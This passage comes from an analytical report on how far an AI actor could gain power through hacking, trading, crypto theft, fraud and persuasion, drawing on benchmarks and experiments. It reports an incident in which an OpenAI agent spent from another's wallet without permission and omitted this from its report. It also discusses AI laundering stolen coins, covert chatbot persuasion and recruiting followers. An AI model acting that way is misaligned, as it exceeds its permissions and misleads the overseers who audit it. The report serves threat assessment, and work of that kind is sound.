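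The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that one organisation's security team quickly contained the initial intrusion, but CISA's testers eventually took over the central Windows system at both organisations. Defenders have to respond well every time an attacker comes back, and an AI attacker can come back often.

### Industrial equipment

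An attacker who wants to damage physical machinery may need similar machinery to practise on. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2009 and 2010. In January 2011 the *New York Times* reported that Israel had tested it at the Dimona nuclear complex on centrifuges nearly identical to Iran's. Few groups other than states could obtain such machines. Without them, the developers would have had little feedback on whether the program damaged a centrifuge.

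AI can shorten the digital part of this work. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, had Claude rehearse attacks on a physical model of a water treatment plant. They estimated that Claude cut the time needed to reconstruct an attack from several weeks to three hours. But the laboratory already had the model plant. An attacker without one would have to build or find one, or rely on simulation.

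The need for replicas protects some targets much more than others. Stuxnet had to damage particular machines without its victims noticing the cause. An attacker who only wants to stop a plant can be far less precise. Operators sometimes stop equipment themselves, as Colonial Pipeline did in 2021 when it shut down a major American fuel pipeline for several days after criminals attacked its business computers. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

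### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models, and they have the advantage of owning the software, so they can search its code and fix flaws before an attacker finds them. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes an exercise in which nine government organisations scanned their published code with AI for a month. They identified 407 possible weaknesses for £13,000 in model use, or about £32 each. Some were already known and blocked by other protections, and the teams fixed all the critical ones. Checking became the bottleneck because the AI produced possible flaws far faster than staff could confirm them. Every fix then had to go through the usual process for changing software.

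Software makers are also fixing flaws faster. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, received fixes for more than a thousand flaws in a single month. At the start of November 2026, experts had not seen a matching rise in attacks.

Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining ready-made hacking software with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to other models. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, so the victims needed to deal with known kinds of weakness. Finding more flaws would not have helped them much.

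Martin reports that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. One likely reason is that defenders' mistakes do more harm. An attacker's agent can fail thousands of times and keep trying, but a defender's agent that wrongly disconnects a hospital's records system causes the kind of disruption it was supposed to prevent.

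Formal verification offers a more lasting defence, because it can rule out whole classes of flaw. Programmers write a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property, and a computer checks every step. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI could greatly reduce this labour, because the computer's check means nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

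A proof about a program covers only the property someone chose to state. For example, a proof that a program cannot crash on inputs up to a set size does not cover larger inputs. A proof about a program also cannot stop an employee from giving away a password.

Over many years these gains may favour defenders, since a proof holds until somebody changes the program. Attackers probably gain more in the short run. They can use a better model on the day they get it, while organisations need time to test and install fixes, and some old equipment can't be updated at all.

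### The five readings

| Reading | Breaking into computers |
|---|---|
| Cost of equipment to begin | An ordinary computer, an internet connection and the use of a model; a median successful run on Zero Energy cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Time per trial | Seconds for a single action; hours or days for a whole intrusion |
| Trials in sequence | Dozens or more (32 steps in The Last Ones), but so short that they fit into hours or days |
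| Checking without touching the world | Easy for software that the attacker can copy and run; hard for defenders' reactions and for industrial equipment |
| Ceiling | Whatever the target's computers hold or control; for the machines themselves, only until the owner regains them |

The ceiling is the least certain of these readings. It rises as owners connect more equipment to networks, and falls when they keep critical machines separate or can run them by hand. It also depends on how many targets an attacker can hit at once. AISI's ranges each simulate a single organisation, and Hugging Face could call on outside specialists while it rebuilt its systems. If an attacker used one flaw against thousands of organisations in the same week, there might be too few specialists to help them all, and recovery could take much longer.

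## Money: trading, fraud and theft

An actor that can do a lot of thinking but has few machines can make money by trading in financial markets, or take it by fraud or theft. Either way, it needs little more than a computer. Trading also requires a stake, because even a brilliant idea that returns 10% earns only $100 on $1,000, and a trader may wait years to find out whether a method works. A thief needs no stake and usually knows at once whether an attempt has succeeded, but then has to keep the money while its owner, the police and the banks try to get it back.

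### Telling skill from luck

Prices move for so many reasons that one good year says little about a trader's skill. Traders judge performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average yearly return above what safe government debt pays, divided by volatility (the typical size of the swings around that average). A fund that beats safe debt by 8% a year with a volatility of 16% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

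Over several years good and bad luck partly cancel. After T years the uncertainty in the average return has shrunk to the volatility divided by √T, so the average is Sharpe × √T times as large as its own uncertainty. Statisticians usually want that multiple to reach about 2 before they rule out luck, which gives

T = (2 / Sharpe ratio)²

A trader with a Sharpe ratio of 1 needs four years of returns to show skill rather than luck, and one with a ratio of 0.5 needs 16. Better thinking shortens the wait if it raises the ratio, but faster thinking does not.

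Some firms get their answer much sooner, since the formula gives about two weeks at a Sharpe ratio of 10. They get near that ratio by making thousands of small bets a day, so that luck averages out quickly, but this takes fast connections, expensive data and enough capital to hold many positions at once.

A trader can also test a strategy on old prices in seconds, but a large search turns up flukes. Out of 1,000 worthless strategies, about 23 will pass the threshold of 2 by luck, so an AI that invents strategies faster will also collect flukes faster. Even a real edge tends to shrink once rivals find it. In a 2016 paper, R. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff studied 97 published ways of predicting American stock returns and found that profits were 58% lower after publication than in the original data.

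### Growing a small stake

The mathematician Jim Simons founded Renaissance Technologies, whose Medallion fund has the best long-term record in trading. According to Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 book *The Man Who Solved the Market*, Medallion earned an average of 66% a year before fees and 39% after fees from 1988 to 2018.

An actor that started with $10,000 and earned 66% a year from the first day would need ln(100,000) / ln(1.66), or about 23, years to reach $1 billion. At 39% a year, it would need 35 years. More starting capital would directly shorten the wait. With $10 million, the actor would need nine years at 66%.

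A very small account might grow faster than this because its orders are too small to move prices. An actor could also trade other people's money, but investors normally want to see a track record first and know who they are dealing with. However, 66% was the average return of the world's most successful fund, and almost everyone who has tried to copy it has failed.

### Why returns fall as a fund grows

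Buying a stock pushes its price up and selling pushes it down, an effect traders call market impact. A common rule of thumb is that this costs the trader the stock's daily volatility multiplied by the square root of the order's share of a day's trading volume.

Suppose a trader correctly expects a stock to rise by 0.5%, and the stock moves 2% on a typical day and trades $100 million a day. If the only cost is that buying pushes up the price, an order for $6.25 million would cost the whole 0.5% and earn nothing. The most profitable order is about $2.8 million, which earns roughly $4,600. The trader couldn't increase that profit by investing more money, but could by finding a similar stock about to rise by 1%, where the best order would be four times as large and the profit eight times as large. Intelligence therefore has a high return in trading as long as there are bigger mispricings left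 to find.

In a 2004 paper, *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, the economists Jonathan Berk and Richard Green applied this to a whole fund. In their model, some managers are skilled, but each extra dollar is harder to invest well. Investors add money after good returns until the fund is so large that they expect it only to match the market. Imagine a manager who beats the market by 10 percentage points a year on the first dollar and loses one point for every billion added. At $5 billion, the fund beats the market by 5 points, or $250 million a year, which is the most it can earn above the market return. At $10 billion, it only matches the market, although the manager is as skilled as before.

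Renaissance avoided this by limiting the size of its Medallion fund. It stopped taking new outside investors in 1993, later paid out those who remained, and held the fund to around $10 billion by distributing the profits. A fund of that size earning 66% makes $6.6 billion a year, but the profits can't be reinvested in it, so it makes about the same the next year. In 2020 Medallion gained about 76% while the firm's main fund for outsiders lost about 20%. Some of the world's best traders evidently could not keep their edge in a strategy built for larger sums.

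### AI traders

Many researchers have given language models trading accounts. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) is one of the more careful tests. Beta is the return a portfolio earns by moving with the market, which anyone can get from an index fund. Alpha is the return left after subtracting the returns from the market and from well-known investment strategies, such as buying recent winners.

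Six models each started with $100,000 and traded 56 large American stocks, deciding once every five trading days. They traded through the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026. The simulation showed each headline only after the minute it was published and charged realistic trading costs.

In 91 runs, no model earned a statistically significant alpha. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. The models' stock picks were about as good as picking a random stock from the same industry on the same day, and removing headlines did not make the picks worse. In 2020 the models had 69% of their money in stocks when the market peaked and 14% when it hit bottom. A simple trend-following rule made 19% in 2026, while no model averaged more than 8.1%.

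Wang tested small and mid-sized models, well behind the best available by November 2026. They made each decision in one step, without tools, from public news about the most closely watched companies in the world. Each single run was also a weak test, because an agent would have needed an alpha of roughly 14% a year to stand out from the noise. The average over all the runs is stronger evidence. It makes it unlikely that models like these have much of an edge from reading the news, but it doesn't show what a stronger model could do with its own research and better data.

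Some earlier results looked much better, partly because a test on old data can easily use information that wasn't available at the time. Wang tested a rule that buys a stock after good company news and bets against it after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% a trade when the test matched headlines to prices by date, which let it trade at the day's closing price on news published later that evening. With the true publication times and trades at the next opening price, it lost 0.07% a trade. Models have also memorized some past price moves. GPT-5.6 Luna, given no data, was right 75% of the time about the direction of individual stocks' moves in 2022.

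*Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 18 published studies for such problems. None fully dealt with the timing of information, the model's memory, the choice of stocks, trading costs or the selection of the best-looking set-up, and only four reported results for several kinds of market. One system's risk setting was chosen because it made the most money during the test itself. The paper also cites a reproduction of another system, which had a Sharpe ratio of 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after. By the formula above, it would take 22 years to distinguish the first figure from luck and 83 years to distinguish the second, but the reproduction covered only one year.

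Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Inside the Trading Loop* that their practice account at a broker gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, while a fund that tracks the American stock market gained 14.4%. But fixed rules replaced the language model throughout, so the gain doesn't measure the model's skill. The account also fell by 26.8% from its peak at one point, compared with 6.3% for the market fund, and its Sharpe ratio was lower. In simulated replays of the same months, versions with and without the model's advice finished within about three percentage points of each other.

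An earlier live test supports the same conclusion. In *When Agents Trade* (2025), Qian, Peng and colleagues had agents trade in real time for two months, so the agents could not have known the outcomes in advance. The best agent on Tesla shares had a Sharpe ratio of 6.47, slightly above the 6.00 from buying and holding the shares, but it returned 40.8% compared with 46.9% from holding. Two months is far too short to tell such results apart.

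### Jane Street in 2026

Jane Street, a New York firm that trades its own capital, is a better guide to what skilled traders with fast computers can earn. Its trading revenue in 2025 was $39.6 billion, more than that of Goldman Sachs or JPMorgan Chase, according to the Bloomberg report *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026). eFinancialCareers puts its staff at 3,500, so that revenue was about $11 million per employee. By mid-August 2026, its trading revenue for the year had passed $40 billion, including $16.1 billion in the first quarter, according to PPC Land's *Jane Street loses 15bn as leveraged AI bets collapse in July*.

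Jane Street reached that total despite losing about $15 billion in July. In the Reuters report *Jane Street took $15 billion hit in July tied to Situational Awareness*, Sen (2026) attributes the loss to the firm's exposure to Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that had bet heavily on AI companies. Doherty and colleagues attribute only part of the loss to that stake and another part to bad bets on Asian shares.

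July was Jane Street's first losing month in about a decade. A run of some 120 months without a loss is too long to be luck, so the firm is skilled, but mostly at short-term trading. A partner told staff that this trading seemed "more profitable than ever", while the losses came from larger and slower bets. Some of the revenue in the good months also came from gains on early stakes in companies such as Anthropic, which are not trading profit in the ordinary sense.

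The firm survived because it had enough capital to lose $15 billion and still borrow. In August it was selling $14.6 billion of bonds, partly to pay for technology. Situational Awareness had less room for losses. When its bets fell, its lenders demanded more security (margin calls), and it sold a large part of its portfolio to the rival firm Citadel. Borrowing is the obvious way for a clever trader with a small stake to grow faster, but it lets a lender force the trader to sell during a bad month, even if the bets would eventually have paid off.

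### Stealing digital currency

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion of digital currency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. The thieves had broken into a computer at one of Bybit's software suppliers 17 days earlier, according to the supplier's investigation. A trader who started with $10,000 and earned Medallion's returns would need more than 23 years to make as much.

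Digital currency is easy to steal quickly because anyone who has an account's secret key can empty it, and no bank can delay or reverse the payment. Much of it is held in *smart contracts*, programs that store and transfer money automatically according to rules in their code. A mistake in the code can let a stranger withdraw everything. As with ordinary software, an attacker can rehearse on a private copy, and the copy can include the balances that the code controls.

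*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents can repeat 541 real blockchain thefts. For each theft, the agent gets an isolated copy of the blockchain as it was just before the attack and has up to 30 minutes per attempt. On a set of 200 cases, GPT-5.5 took a simulated $57.4 million at a cost of $2.39 per case, or about $480 in all. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro took $44.7 million at 37 cents per case.

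These sums overstate what a thief could make, because the researchers told the agents what kind of flaw each contract had and where it was. When agents had to find the flaw themselves, the best one identified it correctly in 37.5% of cases. All the flaws had already been exploited, and the models may have read about many of them in training. On thefts from 2025 or later, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell from 36.3% to 20.9% for finding flaws, but only from 44.9% to 38.8% for exploiting them. The median theft in the collection brought in $49,000 and the mean was $2.1 million, so a few large cases account for most of the total.

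Results also depend on how realistic the test is. *OpenAI Just Showed That AI Can Drain a Crypto Wallet… on Purpose* (Harvey, February 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex could drain vulnerable contracts 72% of the time. That test, EVMbench, supplied the code in advance and ran on blank local copies. In *CyberChainBench*, where agents faced real balances and connections to other contracts, GPT-5.5 captured on average 44% of what the original thief had taken.

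A company can normally fix its software, but the owners of a smart contract can change it only if they designed it to allow changes, and only 153 of the 541 contracts allowed them. The agents produced a working repair in less than a quarter of the cases where the researchers could test one. Owners can still check a contract before they put money into it, and cheap AI makes these checks much more affordable.

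An AI system has already used somebody else's wallet without being told to. On 26 June 2026, an internal OpenAI model was updating a trading app on a test network, where the tokens have almost no real value (Grigera Naón, 2026, *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*). It needed tokens to pay the network's fees but had no permission to spend any. After failing to get free ones, it checked 362 wallets whose passwords were already public and paid from one that held enough. According to its logs, it considered whether it had permission and decided the spending was acceptable because the tokens had no cash value. It then left the payment out of its report.

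The amount was trivial and the wallet had almost no protection, so the incident is weak evidence about an AI's ability to steal. It is better evidence about oversight, because OpenAI didn't find the payment until 25 September, three months later, while auditing old records. The company has since cut off internet access in similar tests and set up alerts for models that go online without permission.

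### Fraud

Fraud depends more on talking to people than on writing code. Americans reported losing $2.95 billion in 2024 to impostors posing as government officials, companies, relatives or others the victims trusted, according to the US Federal Trade Commission. The true figure is probably higher, since many victims never report. Firms lose large sums in a similar way. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated fakes of senior colleagues.

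This kind of fraud used to need many people to write to each victim, answer questions and keep the story straight for weeks, and criminal groups have filled whole compounds with workers to do it. AI can replace much of that labour, and a failed approach costs almost nothing. But AI can't so easily make each victim richer. In 2024 the FBI recorded about 21,400 complaints about fraudulent business payments, most of them involving impersonation, with losses of $2.77 billion, or about $129,000 per complaint. At that average, a fraudster who wanted $1 billion would have to succeed nearly 7,800 times, and warnings would spread long before then.

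### Keeping the money

A bank can stop a payment or hold the money once it arrives. In 2024, when victims of online crime reported quickly enough for the FBI to try to freeze the money, it froze roughly $560 million of $850 million, or about two thirds. There were only about 3,000 such cases, and most victims notice too late.

Digital currency is harder to freeze, but it is easier to follow because most blockchains publicly record every payment. Two months after the theft from Bybit, its chief executive said that investigators could still trace about 69% of the money, had lost track of 28% and had frozen less than 4%. Tracing stolen coins doesn't recover them, but it helps exchanges identify and refuse them, and thieves mostly need an exchange or a dealer to turn large amounts into ordinary money.

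The difficulty of laundering stolen money slows some thieves more than others. In 2016 a hacker took about 120,000 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex. When US authorities caught him in early 2022, he had moved only about 25,000 of them. The authorities seized about 94,000, by then worth $3.6 billion. North Korea moves money faster because it has experienced launderers and its thieves don't fear arrest at home. An AI acting alone could plan the laundering and make thousands of small transfers, but it would still need dealers with enough cash to buy the coins, and they charge for the risk.

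Identity checks obstruct both honest and dishonest actors. Banks and brokers must verify who their customers are, so an AI without a legal identity needs a human partner, a company or stolen documents before it can trade shares or hold dollars. Anyone can open a digital-currency wallet without such checks, so an AI could hold stolen coins from the start and spend some of them directly, for example on computing rented from sellers who do few checks.

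### Trading and taking compared

An actor with almost no resources can commit fraud or theft, and either can pay within days. Building a trading business from a small stake takes years, but nobody tries to recover the profits, and a firm the size of Jane Street can earn more than ten times as much each year as the largest single theft took.

| Reading | Trading | Theft and fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of equipment to begin | A computer and a brokerage account, plus a stake; far more for high-speed trading | A computer and the use of a model; $0.37 to $2.39 per simulated theft in *CyberChainBench* |
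| Time per trial | Seconds to make a trade, but 4 years to confirm skill at a Sharpe ratio of 1 and 16 at 0.5 | Minutes on a copy of a smart contract; days or weeks for a large theft or fraud |
| Trials in sequence | Many, because methods stop working as rivals adapt | Often few, because one large success can be enough |
| Checking without touching the world | Partial: tests on old prices are fast but misleading | Easy for smart contracts; hard for victims' reactions and banks' controls |
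| Ceiling | Billions of dollars a year for the best firms, limited by market impact and capital | About $1.5 billion in the largest case, less whatever others freeze or the thief cannot launder |

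## Persuasion: changing minds and winning allies

An actor with little capital can gain power by getting other people to use theirs. Voters can put a friendly government in office, an official can sign an order, and a follower can open a locked door. Persuading any of them takes only words, which AI produces very cheaply, but the words have to reach someone who will listen.

How hard persuasion is depends on whom the actor needs to persuade. Changing public opinion requires holding the attention of millions of people, because even a good campaign moves only a small share of them. Winning the trust of a minister or a chief executive requires access to that person and often years of good conduct. Recruiting followers who will act may require searching a large crowd for the few who are already willing. Researchers have mostly studied opinions, so there is much less evidence on trust and recruitment.

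### Experiments on political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the best-known experiments. Nearly 77,000 British adults took part, and 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues in conversations that averaged nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points, or by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36 to 42% of the effect remained.

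Voters' opinions of presidential candidates are harder to change. In a *Nature* study, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. Support for that candidate rose by only 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the gain remained a month later, according to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025). A similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs moved opinion by at least 10 points. Voters had been hearing about both candidates for years and had probably thought much less about psychedelics.

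AI has not clearly beaten good human persuasion. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared a chatbot with a three-minute video of a teacher. Both argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points, but the gain shrank to about 5 points after five weeks. In a second experiment on three issues, the chatbot did no better than campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

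Researchers disagree about how much the conversation itself adds. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither interaction nor tailoring was clearly better than a generic message. Even if AI is only as persuasive as a good advertisement or a skilled canvasser, it is far cheaper than the canvasser. Chen and colleagues paid about five cents per conversation to run the chatbot.

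### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured what made some models more persuasive than others. Using ten times the computing power in training added about 1.6 points. How developers refined a model afterwards could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. Giving the model personal details about the participant added less than half a point, although much of the public worry about AI persuasion is about this kind of targeting.

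The most effective of the eight instructions the researchers tried was to use facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for just telling the model to be persuasive. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation and only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

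The false claims were probably not what persuaded people, since a model told to make up facts was no more persuasive than one told to use real ones. They may just be a side effect of producing a lot of evidence quickly. They are a liability for a campaign because opponents can expose them.

Small groups could build a persuasive model too. The researchers trained a scoring program on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, then used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the older GPT-4o. A group copying the method would need tens of thousands of real conversations, and collecting them would take more time and money than the computing.

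### Why the effect shrinks outside the laboratory

In these experiments, researchers paid people to take part and no rival argued back. Outside experiments, people must first choose to listen. To measure how many do, Chen and colleagues ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms offering people a dollar to talk with their chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages.

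Suppose a campaign showed this advertisement to 130 million Americans, about half of all adults. The number of opinions it would still have changed after about a month is

people reached × share who engage × immediate effect × share of the effect remaining

or 130,000,000 × 0.0088 × 0.13 × 0.38, which is about 57,000. That is one person for every 2,300 who saw the advertisement. Chen and colleagues spent about $264 on advertising and gift cards for their 73 conversations, so at the same price the whole campaign would cost roughly $4 million.

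Better arguments mainly raise the immediate effect. Doubling that effect to 26 points would double the result to about 114,000. Getting 10% of people to engage would raise the result to more than 600,000 without any improvement in the arguments. A clever actor can write more enticing advertisements, but they must compete for attention with everything else on people's phones.

The 57,000 changed opinions would be scattered across the country, which limits their effect on even a close election. Joe Biden would not have won outright in 2020 without Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin, where his margins totalled about 43,000 votes. Only about 4,000 of the changed opinions would be in those three states, and reaching every adult there would raise that to about 8,000.

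Even these numbers are probably too high, because they assume that the laboratory effect survives in a real campaign and that a changed opinion becomes a vote. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, analysed 49 field experiments and concluded that the best estimate of campaign contact's effect on Americans' choice of candidate is zero. Campaigns did change minds when they contacted voters long before election day, but the effect faded. Near an election, voters already know which party each candidate belongs to, and they hear from both sides.

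Analysis can help campaigns find the voters who are easier to persuade. Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe a campaign group that ran early experiments to learn which voters it could persuade. In one state, targeting voters this way won the group 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls and intuition. AI could do this analysis cheaply, but the experiments would still need real voters and time before the election.

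Rivals can also attack the persuader instead of its arguments. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to correct people's misconceptions about economics. They found that it was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that takes sides

A company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't need to buy attention, because its users come back every day. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether such a company could use that attention to change political views. They built their own chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot used natural openings in conversation to argue secretly against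 each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. If people had been voting on a basic income, the secret persuasion would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the open conversation by about 21.

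Part of the gap exists because the chatbot rarely had an opening to make its argument. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But even on users who did see the argument, the estimated effect was only about 0.07 standard deviations. A passing remark, typically about 54 words long, persuades much less than a sustained discussion. Users of the secretly persuasive chatbot also rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

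This is the best evidence so far on hidden persuasion in everyday use. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions and deliberately kept it restrained. A determined company could go further by training a model to persuade or by slanting its answers on many subjects at once. Other conditions of the test made persuasion easier, since participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week about anything they liked, and the researchers chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views.

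### Owning the channel

Propaganda has worked best for people who controlled a channel and could keep rivals off it. In a 2014 paper, the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott studied RTLM, the Rwandan radio station that urged its listeners to kill Tutsi in 1994. Hills blocked the signal in some villages but not in others, which let him compare them. He estimated that the broadcasts led about 51,000 people, or a tenth of all perpetrators, to join the violence. The broadcasts added to killing that officials, soldiers and militias were already organising.

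By contrast, Peter Selb and Simon Munzert (2018) found that Hitler's speeches had a negligible effect on the Nazi vote across five national elections before the dictatorship, except in the presidential runoff of 1932, which followed a very short and one-sided campaign. They compared places where Hitler spoke with similar places where he did not.

Radio had a larger effect, and its direction depended on who controlled it. Maja Adena and colleagues (2015) found that the Nazis gained support more slowly in areas with radio reception while the democratic government chose the political news. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and his party controlled the broadcasts, radio helped the Nazis instead. Hitler got control of the radio because a few conservative politicians persuaded President Hindenburg to appoint him, not because he had won over a majority of Germans.

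An actor with no channel of its own for reaching people can try to use someone else's. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) describes two covert campaigns whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators also used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials.

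The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets over 15 months. One of those outlets had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also had ChatGPT write batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the campaigns 4 and 5 on a six-point severity scale, and that they were the first it had reported that it considers high-impact. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the stories in established outlets appeared to reach more people than the fake accounts did. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, had told Michigan Public (2024) that AI doesn't solve the main problem, which is distribution.

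Nobody has measured how many opinions either campaign changed, and reaching people does not necessarily persuade them. Some of the evidence comes from the operators' reports to their superiors, which they had good reason to exaggerate. The cases do show that writing comments in bulk, the cheapest part of the work, achieved the least. The parts that reached an audience relied on real editors and researchers, who unknowingly lent the campaigns their credibility.

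### Are people hard to fool?

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the psychologist Hugo Mercier argues that we should expect persuasion to have weak effects. People compare what they hear with what they already believe and consider whether the speaker is competent and has something to gain. Propaganda therefore works mainly on people who already agree with it. The research on German radio supports this, since antisemitic broadcasts had the most effect in places with a long history of antisemitism and backfired in places with little.

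Mercier adds that people often fail to act on the false stories they do accept. In 2016 a rumour spread that a Washington pizzeria was hiding a child-abuse ring. Many Americans told pollsters they believed it. Some left bad reviews online, but only one man went there with a gun to free the children.

The best evidence against him comes from long, personal conversations. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had people describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with GPT-4. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that such conversations worked equally well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert.

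Mercier could fairly reply that these people sensibly changed their minds because they heard good evidence. But his account depends on listeners being able to judge what they hear, and nobody can check 25 factual claims during a nine-minute chat. The participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments moved towards the model's position even though many of its claims were wrong. People may easily reject a stranger's slogan but find it much harder to resist a patient, well-informed partner who answers every objection. If so, the main protection against AI persuasion is that people seldom give an AI that much time to persuade them.

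### Getting people to act

Changing people's minds and getting them to act are different skills. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. In the larger of two experiments, the share who signed rose by 19.7 percentage points. The models and methods that changed attitudes most did not win the most signatures. Supplying facts was the best way to change attitudes but the least effective of eight ways to get people to sign. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause.

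Recruitment is therefore largely a search for sympathisers, which suits an AI that can hold millions of conversations at once. If one person in 100,000 would take a serious risk for a chatbot, a service with 100 million users would have 1,000 such people. That rate is only an illustration, because no experiment has asked people to risk prison, which is a much larger request than signing a petition. A search this wide would also reach many people who would report the attempt. An actor with money could pay people to help instead, and would need less loyalty from them.

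Some users become attached to an AI without any campaign to win them over. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. Complaining online takes little effort, but the complaints changed a large company's decision about which model to run.

### Winning over a few powerful people

Trust usually takes years to earn. Günter Guillaume, an East German spy, moved to West Germany in 1956 and worked his way up through the Social Democratic Party. By 1972 he was a personal aide to the chancellor, Willy Brandt. Police arrested him in 1974, and Brandt resigned within weeks. Thinking faster would not have helped Guillaume much, because his colleagues trusted him for his record of reliable work. Criminals who impersonate a colleague avoid the wait by exploiting the victim's existing trust in that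 person, but they lose it as soon as the victim checks who they are.

AI systems may get this access much sooner, because powerful people already ask them for advice. Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, said in 2025 that he regularly used ChatGPT and a French rival for a second opinion. The chatbot in Velez and colleagues' experiment rarely had a chance to discuss basic income, but an adviser can discuss a decision whenever an official asks about it. Unlike a spy, the same model can also advise thousands of officials at once.

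No experiment has tested whether an AI could steer a leader's decisions this way. Leaders also hear from staff, experts and opponents who want something different, and they may drop an AI adviser after a bad recommendation. The danger is greatest where one person can act quickly and alone and nobody else sees the advice.

### The five readings

| Reading | Mass persuasion | Targeted persuasion |
|---|---|---|
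| Cost of equipment to begin | About 5 cents of computing per conversation, plus a channel; roughly $4 million to recruit 1.1 million people through advertising | A computer and the use of a model; access to the right person is the scarce input |
| Time per trial | Minutes for the immediate effect; a month or more to see what lasts | Minutes for a small request; months or years to earn a leader's trust |
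| Trials in sequence | Few, because an actor can test many messages at once | Many with any one person, but an AI can approach thousands of people in parallel |
| Checking without touching the world | Partial: tests on paid volunteers are quick but can greatly overstate the effect in ordinary use | Poor: nobody can rehearse reliably on a particular leader |
| Ceiling | Often near zero in contested elections; much higher for whoever controls the channel | Whatever the person controls, until they change their mind or lose their position |

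## Research done on computers: mathematics, code-breaking and better AI

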